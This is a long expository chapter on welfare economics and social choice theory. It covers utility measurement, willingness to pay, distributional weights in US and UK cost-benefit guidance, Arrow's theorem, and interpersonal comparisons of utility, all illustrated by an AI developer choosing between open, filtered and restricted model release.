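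Deaths can raise the average score. Suppose nine people score 8 and a tenth scores 3, for an average of 7.5. If an attack kills the tenth person, the average in the next survey will be 8. The ONS survey also leaves out people in care homes, who may depend heavily on hospitals.

Analysts can correct for deaths by counting the years of life lost. If a healthy year is worth 7 WELLBYs, each lost year is valued at £91,000 at the standard price per WELLBY. That is more than the £70,158 from which officials derived the lower figure, because the standard price is higher. Using each victim's own score would be worse, because protecting unhappy people would seem less worthwhile. A year lost by someone who scored 3 would count as only 2 WELLBYs. In practice, the Green Book values risks to life separately, with a standard price for small changes in the risk of death.

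## Measuring preferences with choices, gambles and money

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, or say they would choose. This can show how much people value protection, which a satisfaction survey would miss.

Suppose an ordinary user in the running example chooses open release over filtered release, and filtered release over restricted access. Her choices reveal only an order. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe that order, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Filtered release gives her 1 unit less utility than open release on the first set of numbers, and 98 units less on the second. Economists call numbers that show only an order ordinal utility. In the 1930s John Hicks and Roy Allen showed that an order is enough to explain what people buy at different prices. But a developer weighing her annoyance against someone else's safety also needs to know how large the annoyance is.

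### From an order to a scale

Choices between gambles reveal more. The developer can ask the user to choose between filtered release for certain and a gamble that gives open release with probability p and restricted access otherwise. If p is 99% she will probably gamble, and if it is 10% she will probably take the filter. Suppose she is indifferent when p is 80%. If the utility of open release is 1 and that of restricted access is 0, the utility of filtered release is

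0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

This calculation assumes that she values a gamble at its expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that people choose as if they did this whenever their preferences meet four conditions, or axioms. For any gambles L, M and N:

- Completeness: the person prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
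- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M for her, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p, above 0 and below 1, at which she is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers a given chance of L to the same chance of M when both come with N the rest of the time.

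The theorem also implies that if a utility function u fits her choices, then so does a + b × u, for any number a and any positive number b, and that no other function does. She could instead score restricted access at 10 and open release at 50, which would put filtered release at 42. On both scales, the step from filtered to open release is a quarter as large as the step from restricted access to filtered release. Her utility is therefore cardinal, with an arbitrary zero and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

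People sometimes violate each of the four axioms. Someone who can't rank a poor democracy against a comfortable dictatorship violates completeness. Someone who would reject a better model if it carried any chance of an engineered pandemic violates continuity. That refusal is hard to sustain, because most people accept a tiny risk of death whenever they drive to a shop.

Independence has attracted the most criticism. The French economist Maurice Allais noticed that many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices, because the first implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and the second implies the reverse.

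One explanation is that people value certainty for its own sake. In the running example, the user compares a certain option with a gamble. If she values certainty itself, she will demand a higher chance of open release before she gambles, and the 0.8 will overstate how much she likes the filter. A researcher could check the figure by asking her to choose between two gambles instead.

The arbitrary unit causes more trouble once there is a second person. The same questions would place a hospital patient on a scale from 0 for open release to 1 for filtered release, but they would not reveal whether his whole scale covers a larger stake than hers. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget’s (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not*, makes this point about the many utility functions that he and other economists have estimated. They can recover each person's function only up to the factor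 b, and b is what matters for comparing people. (Whether utility from gambles measures welfare at all is a question for later.)

### Willingness to pay

Money seems to solve this problem because everyone's answers come in the same unit. A person's willingness to pay for something is the most money she would give up to get it. If the user would pay $30 a year to get rid of the filter and the patient would pay $50 a year to keep it, an analyst can subtract one amount from the other.

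Economists prefer to infer these amounts from behaviour. They might compare the prices of similar houses at different distances from a park, or add up the time and fares visitors spend getting to a free beach. When there is no such evidence, they ask people directly. HM Treasury accepts these answers only as a fallback, because they are often biased or inconsistent.

A developer could partly gauge how much a filter burdens customers by watching how many leave for a more expensive competitor with a less restrictive filter. The filter's benefit is harder to observe. Patients don't buy protection for their hospital's computers, and a hospital that does may consider only its own losses. Economists do at least have a standard method for valuing the prevention of deaths.

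Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, so it does not mean that anyone in the group has agreed to die for $10 million.

Most of the reliable evidence on the value of a life comes from wages. In Viscusi's example, workers earn an extra $1,200 a year for a job with an added 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which implies a value of $12 million per life. Some American agencies use a similar figure, in 2022 dollars. Before adopting this method, agencies valued a life at the person's lost earnings, so a retiree would have counted for very little.

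For example, suppose a filter lowers the yearly risk of dying in a hospital cyberattack from 2 in a million to 1 in a million for 50 million people. It prevents 50 deaths a year on average, a benefit of $600 million at $12 million per death. If 100 million users would each pay $5 a year to be rid of the filter, its burden is $500 million, and the filter is worth having. If it prevents only 40 deaths, the benefit falls to $480 million and the filter is no longer worth having. Nobody can estimate a new filter's effect on hospital deaths precisely enough to distinguish 40 from 50.

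The method also works only for small risks. A person who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk usually could not pay $1 million to remove a 1 in 10 risk, because few people have that much. The method therefore needs care when applied to spending to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Some officials respond to uncertainty by leaving out the money value. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency did this in January 2026 for the health benefits of cleaner air. The agency argued that its usual estimates conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified, and said it would still estimate how far its rules cut emissions while it considered other techniques. The worry about false precision is reasonable, but leaving out a value can also mislead. If an agency treated the hypothetical filter this way, its summary would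 list a burden of $500 million and no figure for the lives saved.

### The compensation test

Analysts who add up willingness to pay apply a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. This test is the usual justification for cost-benefit analysis.

In the running example, moving from filtered release to open release benefits ordinary users and vetted organisations but harms people exposed to attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that users value the change at $40 million, vetted organisations value it at $30 million, and patients value keeping the filter at $50 million. The gains exceed the losses by $20 million, so open release passes. The winners could pay the patients $50 million and share the remaining $20 million.

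If the winners paid the losers, everyone would prefer the change, and the Pareto principle would support it too. But the test doesn't require payment, and usually nobody pays. Without it, patients bear a greater risk of attack so that other people can have a more convenient model.

Defenders of the test have two main replies. The first is that a government makes thousands of decisions, so people who lose from one will gain from another, and nearly everyone comes out ahead if each decision passes the test. The second is that governments can correct unfair results more cheaply through taxes and benefits than by distorting each policy. Viscusi makes the second argument and adds that elected legislators approve taxes and benefits, whereas officials write the rules for cost-benefit analysis.

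Both replies are weaker for AI security than for, say, road building. Losses may not balance out over time if the same poorly defended hospitals are exposed every time a developer releases a stronger model. The tax system of the developer's country can't compensate a patient in Manila. The company deciding on a release can't tax anyone, but it could pay for repairs at exposed hospitals or offer them free security tools, which would make some of the hypothetical compensation real.

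### Who has to pay whom

The example treated $50 million as both the amount patients would pay to keep the filter and the amount they would accept to lose it. In practice, people usually demand more to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it. One reason is that income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. Another is that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

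Suppose the patients would pay $50 million to keep the filter but would demand $90 million to give it up, while the winners' figure is $70 million either way. If the developer has a right to release the model openly, the patients have to buy their protection. Their $50 million is less than the winners' $70 million, so open release goes ahead. If the patients have a right to protection, the winners have to buy it from them, and $70 million is less than the $90 million the patients would demand, so the filter stays. The outcome depends on who holds the right, even though everyone's preferences are the same in both cases.

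The analyst therefore has to decide who holds the right before comparing the amounts. The law may not settle this for a new kind of AI model, and both sides will claim the right. The gap between the two amounts also depends on what is at stake. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, advised American officials to consult Tunçel and Hammitt's review of the gap's typical size for different kinds of outcome.

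### Why a dollar is not a unit of welfare

Willingness to pay also rises with income. A well-paid engineer may offer $200 to avoid a nuisance, while a hospital cleaner may offer only $20 to avoid a serious danger because that is a large part of what she has left after rent. If the analyst adds up the offers, the nuisance counts ten times as much as the danger.

According to Viscusi, most studies of wages find that the value of a statistical life rises by about 0.5% to 0.7% for each 1% rise in income. American agencies use a single figure for everyone instead of a higher one for richer people, which values a poor person's safety at more than she would pay for it. Viscusi supports this on grounds of fairness.

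Distributional weights extend the idea to other gains and losses. The analyst multiplies each group's gains and losses in money by a weight that is larger for poorer groups. In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal regulation, offered agencies this formula:

weight = (median income ÷ group's income)^1.4.

The exponent describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With an exponent of 1.4, a 1% rise in income makes an extra dollar worth about 1.4% less. A dollar to someone on half the median income counts as much as 2^1.4, or about $2.64, to someone on the median, and a dollar to someone on twice the median counts as about 38 cents. The table below gives the weights for several exponents.

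| Group's income | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 (Britain) | 1.4 (US, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the median | 1.93 | 3.00 | 4.17 | 4.66 |
| Half the median | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2.46 | 2.64 |
| The median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice the median | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Ten times the median | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

These weights only convert money into estimated utility. Giving extra priority to people because they are worse off is a further step.

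Suppose that patients in the example have half the median income, ordinary users have the median and the people behind the vetted organisations have twice the median. With an exponent of 1.4, the move to open release is worth

40 × 1 + 30 × 0.38 − 50 × 2.64 = −80.6,

or a loss of about $81 million, where the unweighted sum was a gain of $20 million. The exact exponent hardly matters here, since any figure above about 0.35 makes the total negative.

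### The American experiment with weights

The formula appeared in a footnote to Circular A-4, OMB's guidance on analysing regulations, and in its companion on federal spending, Circular A-94. The new A-4 replaced the 2003 version. According to Robinson, the draft had drawn 4,492 comments. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that weighting is feasible for many federal agencies and is a way to overcome bias against people on low incomes.

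Viscusi, one of the draft's official reviewers, objected to the assumptions behind the formula. The formula relies on the utilitarian sum and gives everyone the same utility function, although people's preferences differ. He also found no way to reproduce the figure of 1.4. OMB said it considered six lines of evidence but did not explain how it combined them. One of them, a review of published estimates, produced an estimate of 1.6.

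These are fair complaints, but an unweighted sum also makes an assumption. It uses an exponent of 0, which treats a dollar as worth as much to a millionaire as to a cleaner. That is much harder to believe than an exponent of 1.4. Viscusi himself accepts that an extra dollar is usually worth less to people as they get richer. He argues that analysts should report the effects on each income group and leave the weighing to politicians, because economists have no special expertise in it.

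He also argued that weights waste money. If a family earns $25,000 and the median income is $75,000, their $25,000 house counts as $116,400. The government might then spend $100,000 protecting the house, even though the family would rather have $70,000 in cash. This is a strong argument if someone will actually give them the cash. Otherwise, the choice is between protecting the house and doing nothing for them, and the weighted figure may be the better guide.

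In another of his examples, a street has a 1 in 100 risk of disaster. Protecting a $50,000 house is worth $882 after weighting if the owner's income is also $50,000, but protecting a $400,000 house is worth only $384 if its owner earns $400,000. If the street has two of the cheaper houses, spending $882 on each is justified. If it has one of each kind, only $633 per house is justified, so the poorer family gets less protection because its neighbour is rich. This matters when the cost of protection rises with the number of houses, but a misuse filter costs about the same however many people it protects, so including a rich person still adds to the case for it.

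His criticism of how the circular handled deaths is harder to answer. OMB told agencies not to weight the value of a statistical life because, it said, a uniform value already included the weights. That would be right if people's own valuations rose by 1.4% for each 1% rise in income. A person on twice the median income would then value her safety 2.64 times as highly as someone on the median income, and applying her weight of 0.38 would bring her value back to the same figure as everyone else's.

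But if valuations rise by only about 0.6%, the weights more than cancel the difference. Viscusi calculated that a worker with a household income of $50,000 would then have a personal value of about $9 million, which weighting would raise to $15.9 million, above the uniform value of $12 million. Agencies that applied OMB's reasoning consistently would therefore have given poorer people's lives a higher value than richer people's, which few officials would want to defend.

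Viscusi had predicted that a Republican or centrist Democratic administration would drop the weights. An executive order by President Trump (Federal Register, 2025) directed OMB to replace the 2023 version of A-4 with the 2003 version. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, less than a year after the 2023 version began to apply to proposed rules. In April, OMB's director withdrew the companion document, Circular A-94, and reinstated its 1992 predecessor (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

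Under the 2003 guidance, agencies should also describe who gains and who loses, but Robinson noted that they often don't. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Tax Law Center researchers Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, who argue that the required analysis is of little use for many tax and benefit rules because it ignores the rules' distributional goals.

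The executive order also required agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to keep the total cost of new regulations below a limit. A costly rule can therefore push the total over the limit even if its benefits are much larger than its costs. The order exempts national security regulations, and this exemption might cover some rules on AI models.

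### British practice

Britain still uses weights. HM Treasury's formula has the same form as the American one, with an exponent of 1.3, and adjusts household incomes for the number of adults and children. Officials must present weighted results beside unweighted ones. If the incomes and amounts in the example were in pounds, officials would report that open release brings a gain of £20 million without weights and a loss of about £71 million with them, and ministers would have to decide which figure to follow.

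The 1.3 comes from a 2008 study by Richard Layard and colleagues, who estimated it from survey answers about happiness, so the British weights have the relabelling problem that Bond and Lang described. Stretching the top of the happiness scale would make extra income seem more valuable to the rich and lower the exponent. The Treasury is also inconsistent about the figure, since its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 for the same quantity when comparing present and future benefits, while listing other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5.

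Even a perfect exponent would correct only for income. Two patients with the same income get the same weight, even if one lives near three hospitals and the other near only one, with no backup for its computers. Analysts have to include that difference in their estimate of each patient's loss, and willingness to pay will reflect it only if the patients know how well their hospitals are protected.

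The formula also needs a reference population to supply the median income. The British version uses the national median. If an American analyst also counted people abroad, a dollar lost by a patient with a tenth of the American median income would count as about $25. Foreign patients could then dominate the analysis of a worldwide release, so the choice of whom to include could matter far more than the choice between 1.3 and 1.4.

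## Combining rankings without comparing people's utility

Distributional weights are based on the assumption that an extra dollar benefits a poor person more than a rich one. The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) denied that economics could establish this. He argued that observers can learn which of two goods a man prefers by asking him or watching what he chooses, but no test can show whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000. Each man knows only his own mind, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction.

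Robbins didn't want people to stop making such comparisons. He thought it convenient to assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, but regarded the assumption as a moral convention. If a member of a high caste insisted that his caste enjoyed its income ten times as much as others did, an economist could call the claim hateful but couldn't refute it. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Robbins called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

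From the 1940s, many economists tried to avoid comparing people's utility and judged policies by the Pareto principle alone. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, objects that this approach ignored how gains and losses were distributed. The principle also cannot rank any of the options in the running example, because the groups disagree about every pair.

### Majority votes that go in a circle

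The groups could vote on two options at a time. Ordinary users and vetted organisations prefer open release to filtered release, so open release wins by two groups to one. Users and patients prefer filtered release to restricted access, so filtered release wins. But patients and vetted organisations prefer restricted access to open release, so each option loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

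If a committee eliminated one option at each vote, the result would depend on the order of the votes. If it first voted between open and filtered release, open release would win and then lose to restricted access. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the outcome.

Groups of unequal size can produce the same circle. Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 are ordinary users, 35 are exposed to attacks and 20 belong to vetted organisations. Open release beats filtered release by 65 to 35, filtered release beats restricted access by 80 to 20, and restricted access beats open release by 55 to 45. The circle would disappear if one group had more than half the people, but only because that group would win every vote.

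When the groups are equal, a more sophisticated voting rule doesn't help. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives a short argument that applies to any rule that treats all people alike and all options alike. Suppose such a rule ranks open release above filtered release, and we then rename the options so that open becomes filtered, filtered becomes restricted and restricted becomes open. The users now have the ranking the patients had, the patients have the vetted organisations' and the vetted organisations have the users'. The three rankings are the same as before, but each is now held by a different group.

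Since the options' names make no difference to the rule, it must now rank filtered release above restricted access. Since it also makes no difference who holds which ranking, the rule must rank them that way in the original case too. Renaming the options once more puts restricted access above open release, which makes the ranking circular. Starting with filtered release above open release leads to the same contradiction in reverse. The rule must therefore rank all three options equally.

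The rankings give no reason to choose among the three tied options, though the options may not be equally good. The developer could draw lots or find out something about the groups that their rankings leave out.

### Arrow's theorem

A rule that declares a tie in this one case might still work well in others. The American economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings into an overall ranking and meet a few modest conditions. In the modern version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), there are five:

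- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the rule ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

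Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. Every rule therefore fails for some possible set of rankings, but groups can still sometimes decide sensibly. For example, majority voting works well when enough people agree. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) gives a procedure for finding a set of rankings that leads any non-dictatorial rule to a contradiction like Condorcet's.

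The running example can also show why the theorem holds. Call a set of people decisive if the rule always follows them when they all agree, whatever anyone else thinks. By the Pareto principle, the whole population is decisive. Suppose that users and patients are decisive together. Both prefer filtered release to restricted access, so the rule ranks filtered release higher. Wherever the rule then places open release, it follows one group against the other two. If it puts open release level with filtered release or above it, open release also ranks above restricted access, which only the users want. If it puts open release below filtered release, only the patients want that.

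Suppose the users were the group that prevailed, getting open release ranked above restricted access. By independence, they will prevail on that pair whenever the groups divide over it in the same way, regardless of where anyone ranks filtered release. Now suppose the groups still divide that way, but everyone prefers filtered release to open release. The combined ranking must put filtered release above open release, by the Pareto principle, and open release above restricted access, because the users prevail on that pair. It must therefore put filtered release above restricted access, as the users wish, even if everyone else prefers restricted access. The users now have power over a second pair, and similar steps extend it to every pair.

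The same argument shows that any decisive set of two or more people contains a smaller decisive set. Repeating the argument eventually leaves a decisive set of one person, who is a dictator.

### The cost of giving up a condition

A developer could give up unrestricted domain if it knew people's preferences would follow a convenient pattern. The best-known pattern is single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are in either direction from that person's favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then always gives a proper ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top.

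The three release options seem to form such a line, from most open to most restricted. Users' and patients' rankings fit it, but the vetted organisations prefer both ends to the middle. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no other line works for rankings like these. Whichever option goes in the middle is some group's least favourite, which cannot happen with single-peaked preferences.

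Sometimes the developer can change the pattern by changing an option. Suppose filtered release exempted the vetted organisations from the filter, as Anthropic's release in June did. If those organisations then ranked it second, filtered release would beat each of the other options by two groups to one. Discussion can also help, since the encyclopedia cites evidence that it sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked. But Sen warns that majority voting tends to be inconsistent when people are dividing something up and each wants the largest share, and security decisions often divide up risks and burdens.

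Giving up social ordering would allow circles again and return power to whoever sets the agenda. A milder version requires strict preferences to be consistent but not ties, so open release could tie with filtered release, and filtered release with restricted access, while open release still beat restricted access. Allan Gibbard showed that such rules, if they meet Arrow's other conditions, always create an oligarchy. The rule ranks one option above another whenever all the oligarchy's members prefer it, and any member can stop the rule from ranking an option above one that he prefers. If everyone belongs to the oligarchy, all three options in the example tie. If only some people do, the oligarchy might exclude the patients. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) notes that replacing social ordering with a ban on circles still leaves some people with vetoes.

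Dropping the Pareto principle helps very little. According to the same paper, Murakami and Wilson proved that the rule must then have either a dictator or an inverse dictator, someone whose preferences it always reverses. Their theorem replaces Pareto only with the assumption that the rule doesn't fix the order of any two options in advance.

A company whose chief executive decides alone gives up the non-dictatorship condition. If the rule copies his ranking, it meets the other four, but patients and users have to hope he wants what is good for them. If he tries to base his ranking on everyone's interests, he has to combine their rankings himself and faces Arrow's problem again.

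### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Independence is the most promising condition to relax, although there is a good reason to require it. Suppose a developer is choosing among open release, a light filter and a strict filter, and picks the option that the most people rank first. The percentages below come from Maskin's example of a three-candidate election.

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
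|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Open release | Light filter | Strict filter |
| 35% | Light filter | Open release | Strict filter |
| 25% | Strict filter | Light filter | Open release |

Open release wins with 40% because the other 60% split their votes between the two filters, even though they all prefer the light filter to open release. If the strict filter's supporters moved it to last place, the light filter would win. Independence rules out this reversal, because nobody would have changed how they rank the light filter against open release.

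It also rules out using information that seems relevant, such as people's views on the strict filter. The filter was available, and those views were as easy to observe as any others, so Arrow's argument that society can't observe people's preferences about unavailable options doesn't apply here.

The Borda count does use such information. With three options, each person gives 3 points to their favourite, 2 to the next and 1 to the last. In the 100-person version of the running example, filtered release scores 215, open release 210 and restricted access 175, so filtered release wins.

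Strategic voters can exploit this. If 20 of the 45 users pretended to rank filtered release last, its score would fall to 195 and restricted access would rise to 195. Open release would win with 210, although nobody had changed their stated preference between open and filtered release. This is risky because if all 45 users did it, restricted access, the option they like least, would win with 220.

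Maskin defends the Borda count by weakening independence. Under his modified condition, the group's ranking of two options may also depend on how many other options each person places between them. If someone ranks a third option between open and filtered release, that suggests a stronger preference between the two. Maskin proves that this holds on average if an observer has no prior reason to expect any option to differ from the others. He then shows that only the Borda count meets both the modified condition and several other conditions that most voting rules satisfy.

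Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended this result from infinitely many voters to a finite number. However, the result depends on its extra conditions. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules for three options that meet the modified condition and other sensible ones but are far from the Borda count.

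The Borda count only partly avoids comparisons between people. Maskin notes that if one person ranks A two places above B, the count treats this as exactly cancelling two people who each rank B one place above A. In the running example, patients rank filtered release two places above open release, while users and vetted organisations each rank it one place below. The count therefore gives a patient's safety exactly twice the weight of a user's convenience, without any evidence about how much either matters.

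The developer can also change these comparisons by adding or removing options. With equal groups, the Borda count is a three-way tie. Suppose the developer splits restricted access into two versions, with and without a help desk, and everyone slightly prefers the one with the help desk. This trivial addition breaks the tie. With four options, the points run from 4 to 1, and restricted access with a help desk scores 9, filtered release 8, open release 7 and restricted access without a help desk 6. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) proposes measuring such effects by removing each option in turn and checking how much of the remaining order changes.

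Other ways of relaxing independence can give different winners. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) defends a rule called Split Cycle, which relaxes both independence and social ordering. When majorities form a circle, the rule ignores the narrowest one. In the 100-person example, the narrowest majority is the 55 to 45 vote for restricted access over open release. Ignoring it makes open release the winner, whereas the Borda count picked filtered release from the same rankings.

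### Sen's diagnosis

Sen attributes Arrow's result to how little information about people the rule can use. In the first decision, patients might die and users might be annoyed. A second decision could have the same three rankings even if the patients risked only slower appointments and the users would lose their jobs without the model. A rule that uses only rankings must treat both decisions the same way. It also can't take into account who is poor or in danger under each option, because Arrow's conditions together exclude that information.

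Measuring the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough. Suppose we infer these utilities from each group's choices between gambles, on a scale from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best.

| Group | Open release | Filtered release | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| People exposed to attacks | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Vetted organisations | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

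Filtered release has the highest total. But the users' choices fit a scale from 0 to 2 just as well, and on that scale open release comes first, with 2.7 against 2.6 for filtered release. If the vetted organisations' scale is doubled instead, restricted access comes first. Sen proved that Arrow's conclusion still holds when the rule uses such utilities but cannot compare them between people.

Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds if a rule can compare how well off different people would be, even if the comparisons show only who would be worse off than whom. Maximin, which selects the option whose worst-off person fares best, uses only these comparisons and meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are allowed. Suppose the worst-off person would be a patient under open release, a user under restricted access, and a vetted worker under filtered release. If the patient would be worse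 off than the user, and the user worse off than the worker, maximin selects filtered release.

Rough comparisons of gains can also be enough for the utilitarian sum. In Sen's example, we can judge without an exact scale that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. If users and vetted organisations in the table have equally large stakes, filtered release has the highest sum whenever a patient's stake is more than 0.9 times as large as theirs. People who disagree about whether a patient's stake is twice or a hundred times as large would therefore choose the same option.

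Sen's solution has limits. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when people can compare both gains and levels of welfare, the feasible rules ignore a range of distributional issues. Sen's solution also doesn't answer Robbins's question about how anyone could make the comparisons, which the next section discusses.

Some theorists would rather relax another condition than answer it. Maskin argues that an observer can check someone's ranking by offering them a choice, but that no similar experiment reveals how strong their preferences are. Choices between gambles reveal attitudes to risk, which may differ from strength of preference. People also have a reason to exaggerate when asked about this strength, even if there are only two options. Maskin would therefore infer it from rankings alone.

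That is a good argument for choosing a voting rule long before anyone knows what the votes will be about. It is weaker for a single release decision, because Maskin's inference assumes an observer who can't tell the options apart in advance. A developer that knows one option could shut down hospitals has better evidence of how much is at stake than how many places apart two options are in a ranking.

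Another possibility is for each person to grade every option from "terrible" to "excellent". Ranking the options by their median grade then meets versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had left grades out. But as the encyclopedia explains, people need a common understanding of the grades. If one person's "poor" is another's "acceptable", and nobody knows how much their standards differ, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies.

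The economist Marc Fleurbaey would let the rule use information about which other options each person finds exactly as good as either of the two being compared. For a user who dislikes the filter, these might include filtered release with a $30 refund. The rule can then depend on whether anyone would rather have someone else's share, which doesn't require comparing how happy people are. It must also include a principle of fairness, so people who disagree about fairness will disagree about the rule.

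## Comparing one person's utility with another's

Maximin and the utilitarian sum both avoid Arrow's impossibility result by comparing people's welfare, but in different ways. The utilitarian sum requires unit comparisons, which compare the size of people's gains and losses. For example, a patient might gain three times as much from a misuse filter as a user loses. Maximin requires level comparisons, which compare how well off people are. For example, a patient under open release might be worse off than a user under restricted access, regardless of how much either would gain from a change of policy.

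People compare both units and levels of utility in everyday life. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives an example of each. A man compares units when he gives $5 towards a mosquito net because he firmly believes that the child who gets it will gain far more than he loses. Anyone who thinks that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave is comparing levels.

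### How the choice depends on the scales

Suppose the developer in the running example asks a new sample of people to choose between gambles, and two of the groups answer slightly differently than before. Each group's scale again runs from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best.

| Group | Open release | Filtered release | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| People exposed to attacks | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
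| Vetted organisations | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Filtered release has the highest total. If we multiply the vetted organisations' numbers by 3, the totals for open release, filtered release and restricted access become 2.2, 1.8 and 3.7, so restricted access ranks first. If we instead multiply the users' numbers by 4, the totals become 4.4, 4.2 and 1.7, so open release ranks first. As before, no group's choices or gambles would show which scale is right.

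These numbers don't measure how well off anyone is, so the developer also needs a baseline for each group to apply maximin. Suppose the baselines are 5 for users, 2 for people exposed to attacks and 8 for vetted organisations.

| Group | Open release | Filtered release | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 6 | 5.8 | 5 |
| People exposed to attacks | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Vetted organisations | 8.4 | 8 | 9 |
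| Worst-off group | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |

Maximin picks filtered release. If the users are much worse off than the developer thought, with a baseline of 1, their row becomes 2, 1.8 and 1. These are now the lowest scores under each option, so maximin picks open release instead. The utilitarian ranking stays the same because the change lowers all three totals by 4.

The reverse can also happen, where a developer could know exactly who is worse off than whom and still be unable to add up gains. If we square every number in the original table, all nine stay in the same order, so each level comparison still holds and maximin still picks filtered release. But the totals become 110.6, 106.6 and 113.3, and restricted access now has the highest utilitarian sum.

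The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a third kind of comparison, which shows only whether each person is above or below a fixed line, such as a minimum standard of safety. This is enough information to apply a rule that minimises the number of people below the line. Arrow's theorem does not exclude such a rule, but the rule does not reflect how far below the line anyone falls.

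Academic fields disagree about whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. In *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a set of slides for a Harvard class, Kopec and Wang contrast computer scientists, who often assume utilities are comparable, with economists, one of whom calls the comparisons scientifically impossible. Robbins would have sided with the economists. Others have proposed several ways to make the comparisons, and each has a serious problem.

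### Imagining another person's life

One proposal is to imagine living as someone else, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. An employee of the developer might ask whether she would rather be a patient under open release, with the patient's fears, or a user under restricted access, with the user's ambitions. Philosophers call her answer an extended preference. If she ranks enough of these lives, she has made level comparisons.

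Her choices between gambles over lives would show her unit comparisons. Suppose she must choose between two lotteries, each giving her an equal chance of being the user or the patient. In the first, she lives under open release either way. In the second, she lives under restricted access if she is the user and filtered release if she is the patient. If she prefers the second, she thinks the patient gains more from the filter than the user loses from restricted access. If she becomes indifferent when her chance of being the patient falls to one in four, she thinks the patient's gain is three times the user's loss.

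Nobody can become someone else, but Greaves and Lederman don't think this is a serious obstacle to having preferences about being someone else. A sick person can prefer to be well even if there is no cure, and it makes sense to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus.

A more serious difficulty is that people may give different answers. Harsanyi argued that they wouldn't if the descriptions of the lives were complete. He thought that people's preferences result from their genes and history, so everyone would rank the lives the same way if the descriptions included those causes.

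Broome objected that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In his example, Olga values understanding more than high earnings, and Neil the reverse. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes and upbringing than a banker with a banker's, and Neil would rather be the banker. Each has taken the causes of both lives into account, but their own histories still affect what they prefer. The objection seems right, and it means Harsanyi's argument fails.

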